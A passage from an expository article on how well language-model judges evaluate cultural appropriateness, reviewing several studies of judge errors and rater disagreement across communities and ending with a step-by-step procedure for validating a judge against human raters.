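| Type of error | Share caught by the six best judges |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistakes | 36% to 72% |
| False facts about the culture | 38% to 69% |
| Concepts drawn too broadly or narrowly | 28% to 47% |
| Wrong connotations | 25% to 55% |
| Missing cultural context | 19% to 31% |

An accuracy score alone would have hidden how many errors the judges missed. When they only had to say whether each sentence contained an error, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time but caught just 24% of the faulty sentences. According to the published figures, about 82% of the sentences had no errors, so a judge that approved everything would have been almost as accurate. GPT-4o's agreement with people on the community-written image rubrics was misleading for the same reason.

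Giving a judge the error categories helped it find more errors but also produced more false alarms. With definitions and examples, Gemma 4 31B's recall rose from 34% to 39% and its precision fell from 60% to 52%, so its F1 barely changed (0.43 to 0.44). Recall rose more for thick errors than for thin ones, but showing only thin errors as examples lowered recall for four of the five thick categories. For two Gemini models, the categories raised recall of thick cultural errors by 10 to 12 points but slightly reduced F1. Including the categories is worthwhile if a person will check the judge's marks, but not if the marks go straight into a score.

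Models developed for Korean or Southeast Asian languages were no better as judges than the strongest general models, even in those languages. Judges caught more thick errors in English responses about Korea and Indonesia than in responses written in Korean and Indonesian, although the errors may have been easier to find in English.

### One judge and two groups that disagree

Even a judge that found every error in *JuICE* would struggle where communities disagree about what counts as an error. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreement in *Jury Duty* using VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of 626 computer-generated images. The images come in pairs, such as an American and a Chinese version of a celebratory meal, and each pair shares a question about taste or custom. For example, people in the United States associate convenience store food with low quality, while people in mainland China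 consider it fresh and reliable.

Five American and five Chinese raters answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters agreed closely within each group, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. But the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12, and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups could tell which culture each picture showed, so they disagreed about the pictures' merits.

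Three models from American developers and three from Chinese developers then rated the same images. Lee and colleagues describe two failures. First, the models rarely used the low end of the scale. They gave a 1 or 2 in only 6% to 16% of their ratings, and in only 10% to 24% of their ratings of the 213 images that American raters scored at 2 or below on average. Second, the models treated American and Chinese images almost alike. American raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and Chinese raters scored them 0.85 points lower, while the models scored them 0.16 points higher.

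The other failure is that the models' ratings can match one group's norm more closely than the other's. On Chinese images, their ratings differed from the Chinese raters' by 0.94 points on average and from the American raters' by 1.83. On American images, they were slightly closer to the American raters'. Instructing the models to answer as an American reduced the bias on Chinese images, but five of the six models stayed closer to the Chinese raters. Showing a model five ratings by people from either group increased the bias. The developer's country shifted the balance between the two groups by only about 0.10 points.

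These two failures are hard to separate. A judge that seldom rates below 3 will agree more with whichever group is more lenient, and on most of the disputed images that was the Chinese group. Lee and colleagues argue that the tilt is more than a side effect of missing low ratings, because it persisted under prompts that restored some of them. But even the most effective of those prompts produced a low rating only 22% to 27% of the time for images the Americans disliked, so the scale was still badly compressed. The study therefore doesn't establish that model ratings generally lean toward Chinese taste. It also had only ten raters, all of them familiar with both cultures. Even so, evaluators should follow its advice to report a judge's agreement with each group separately, because a single figure for agreement with humans depends on which people were chosen as raters.

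### A judge can work for one community and fail for another

Ochieng and colleagues recruited 19 people from five African communities to score 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Each person scored stories written for their own community on a scale from 0 (no cultural relevance) to 100 (strong alignment), and five models applied the same rubric. In the table, rater agreement is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores.

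| Community | Raters | Agreement between raters | Judges' correlation with raters | Judges' average score minus raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

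The correlation shows whether a judge puts stories in the same order as the raters, and the last column shows whether its scores are too high or too low. The judges did well on both for Luo stories. The Xichangana raters gave their stories an average of 24.5, and one objected that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. The judges' averages for these stories were between 60 and 69. With a pass mark of 50, a judge would probably have approved most of the stories that this community found inadequate.

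None of the correlations for AmaXhosa stories was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The two raters agreed well enough that a judge that perfectly matched their shared view could have reached a correlation of about 0.88, so having only two raters doesn't fully explain this result. But the sample of 40 stories leaves a lot of uncertainty, and the highest correlation, 0.40, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

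Such biases run in both directions, so evaluators can't fix them with one adjustment. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared a GPT-5.2 judge with native speakers of ten African languages. The native speakers mostly gave higher scores than the judge, and the gaps varied by language.

A judge's reliability can vary just as much between criteria. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared a Gemini 2.0 Flash judge with one human annotator on 1,238 responses. Agreement was high (a weighted kappa of 0.83) on a criterion that appears to measure language quality. It was only about 0.1 on two others, which seem to correspond to the accurate knowledge and fair picture of variety in Dev and colleagues' definition of cultural fluency. The annotator gave almost every response a zero on these two criteria, while the judge's average scores were about ten times the annotator's. A single score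 combining all the criteria would have made fluent responses with little cultural content look acceptable.

### Judges that ignore culture

Ayad and colleagues tested language models for risky behaviours such as political bias, stereotyping and encouraging delusions. One language model played a user in one of 12 countries and talked to the model under test. A judge then scored the conversation from 1 (behaviour absent) to 10 (strongly present).

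Sixty people, five from each of 12 countries, each read 31 short transcripts and said whether the AI showed a given behaviour, partly showed it or didn't. Their ratings were used to choose a language model as the judge. In one transcript, an AI helps a user keep a record of symptoms that the user blames on *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation of illness. The raters had to decide whether such practical help endorses the belief. The transcripts covered 11 such questions, and the majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one. Raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere. Some of these differences may come from the transcripts, because each country's raters read versions written for that country.

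The best candidate judges reached a weighted kappa of 0.63 with the raters' majority answers. But their answers varied less from country to country than the raters' did. Ayad and colleagues conclude that the judges default to a "modal" perspective, one typical view that they apply everywhere. The kappa may also make the judges look better than they are, because a language model wrote the transcripts and a justification for each possible answer.

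Leaving culture out of the test scenarios can mislead evaluators too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 for political bias when the scenario named no country, and 2.72 across the 12 countries. The first figure comes from only nine conversations, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The model may have been more neutral in the country scenarios. Or the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, may readily detect bias between American progressives and conservatives but miss it in disputes about religion or colonial history, which came up in the non-Western scenarios. Ratings of the full conversations by people in those countries would help show which explanation is right.

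### Standing in for raters and choosing items for them

One possible remedy is to tell a model which culture to represent. Saakyan and colleagues tested this by having four models predict whether most raters from each quadrant of the Inglehart-Welzel map would call an item unsafe. They trained two small models on raters' answers and gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano written instructions. The 7,119 items came from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE.

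The researchers compared the models with a trivial rule that labels everything unsafe. The models did better than the rule on the first two datasets but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three with raters from all four quadrants. For two of those quadrants, no model did clearly better than the rule. Larger models might do better, though even a good model might struggle to predict the majority view of such broad groups. For now, this evidence is a reason not to count a model's answer as the vote of a missing group.

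Models may be more useful for deciding which items people should rate. In a second test, the researchers trained two models to distinguish the 485 D3CODE comments they had flagged as culturally sensitive from 485 that every quadrant judged safe. The models reached F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.71. This is a small gain, since half of the comments were sensitive and labeling every comment sensitive would score 0.67. Only the 0.72 score was statistically significant.

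Even a small gain can save raters' time. Suppose a model flags 75% of sensitive items and 34% of all others, which would give an F1 of about 0.72 in a balanced test like this one. If 100 of 1,000 ordinary items were sensitive, the model would flag about 380 items, including 75 of the sensitive ones. Raters who read 380 items chosen at random would find about 38 sensitive ones. The model would miss 25 sensitive items, so evaluators should also send raters a random sample of unflagged items. Evaluators also need a first batch of ratings from every group, because the researchers trained their models on comments that people had already rated.

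### When people disagree with each other

The best argument for model judges is that human raters are an imperfect standard. In CuBEs, agreement between raters from the same country averaged a weighted kappa of 0.28, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. The best judge's 0.63 looks high by comparison. When Feng and colleagues had people rate cultural markers on a seven-point scale, two raters differed by 1.8 points on average.

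However, the judge's score of 0.63 measures agreement with a majority of raters, which is steadier than any individual rater. Suppose each rater gives the group's typical yes-or-no answer 70% of the time. Two raters will then agree 58% of the time, while a judge that always gives the typical answer will match the majority of five raters 84% of the time. A sixth, equally consistent rater would match that majority 64% of the time, so the judge's lead is 20 points when both are compared with the majority, rather than 26. Where raters are this inconsistent, a good judge could well be a better guide to the typical view than one or two people.

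Model judges can also find errors that people overlook. In *JuICE*, native speakers accepted 84% to 93% of the errors that models had marked, depending on the model and the setting, and 64% to 87% of those that other native speakers had marked. This makes the models useful assistants but not better judges of culture, since they mostly marked plain mistakes that are hard to dispute.

A judge that makes many individual errors may still rank models correctly if its errors don't favour any of them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a comparison of chatbots in Indian languages. Agreement between the judge and people was modest when each chose between two responses (a kappa of 0.49) and lower when they scored responses directly (0.31). It was especially low for some languages, including Bengali. Yet the judge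 and people ranked the models similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A company choosing between models could use such a ranking to make a shortlist, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough for Bengali speakers.

Low agreement can also mean that a community is divided, and a single score from a judge then hides that division, which is what evaluators most need to know about. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level there is hardly any shared view for a judge to match. Five of the 12 countries in CuBEs fall below 0.2. Where agreement is that low, evaluators should first find out why their raters disagree, for example by reading their explanations.

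### How to validate a judge

Some evaluators never compare their judge with people, as several entries in the review of multilingual judges show. Choi and colleagues did more than most for XL-SafetyBench. A native speaker from each of seven countries checked the judge's decisions on 50 cultural scenarios, and the researchers compared several judges with each other. But a human ceiling requires more than one person per country, and several judges can share a bias, as the six models in VOIR DIRE did.

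A fuller check could go as follows:

1. Draw about 100 items for each cultural group, a number that Omar and colleagues found is often enough for their test. Include outputs from every model under evaluation.
2. Have at least three raters from the group judge each item, or about ten if a minority's objections matter.
3. Write and adjust the judge's instructions on other items, so that the check isn't a test of questions the judge has already practised.
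4. Leave out each rater in turn and measure how well that person matches the rest. Then measure how well the judge matches the same people.
5. For each group, report the judge's agreement, its average difference from the raters, the share of faulty items it catches and the share of good items it flags.
6. Sort the errors it missed by type, and look especially at omissions and connotations.
7. Run the judge several times and report how much its scores change.

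With ten raters from each of four groups, this takes 4,000 ratings and costs about $800 at the rates used earlier. Having people rate all 500 items would cost $4,000.

The catch rates in step 5 have to be separate for each group because unequal ones can create a false difference or hide a real one. Suppose raters would reject 30% of a model's messages in both Java and Lagos. The judge catches 80% of the faulty messages in Java and 40% in Lagos, and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones in each place. It will flag 27.5% of the messages in Java and 15.5% in Lagos, so the model will seem to serve Lagos better. Evaluators can correct for this:

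true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For Lagos, this gives (0.155 − 0.05) ÷ (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.30, which is correct. But a check of 100 messages would include only about 30 faulty ones, so the estimated catch rate could easily be 18 points too high or too low. The corrected figure could then be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Evaluators who want to compare groups as well as screen messages will need several times as many human ratings.

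If a judge detects some errors well and others badly, evaluators can divide the work between it and human raters. For the condolence messages in Java, the judge might reject those that use the wrong form of address or mention deadlines, provided it catches these errors reliably. Office workers would then rate a sample of the messages it approved, since these could still lack a courtesy or contain an unlucky image.

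The company should repeat the check whenever it switches to a new judge model, changes the instructions or adds a cultural group. Rerunning the judge on the human-rated items every few months is also worthwhile, because some providers update a model without changing its name. If the judge's scores on those items have changed, the company can't tell whether a change in its evaluation results comes from the model being evaluated or from the judge.
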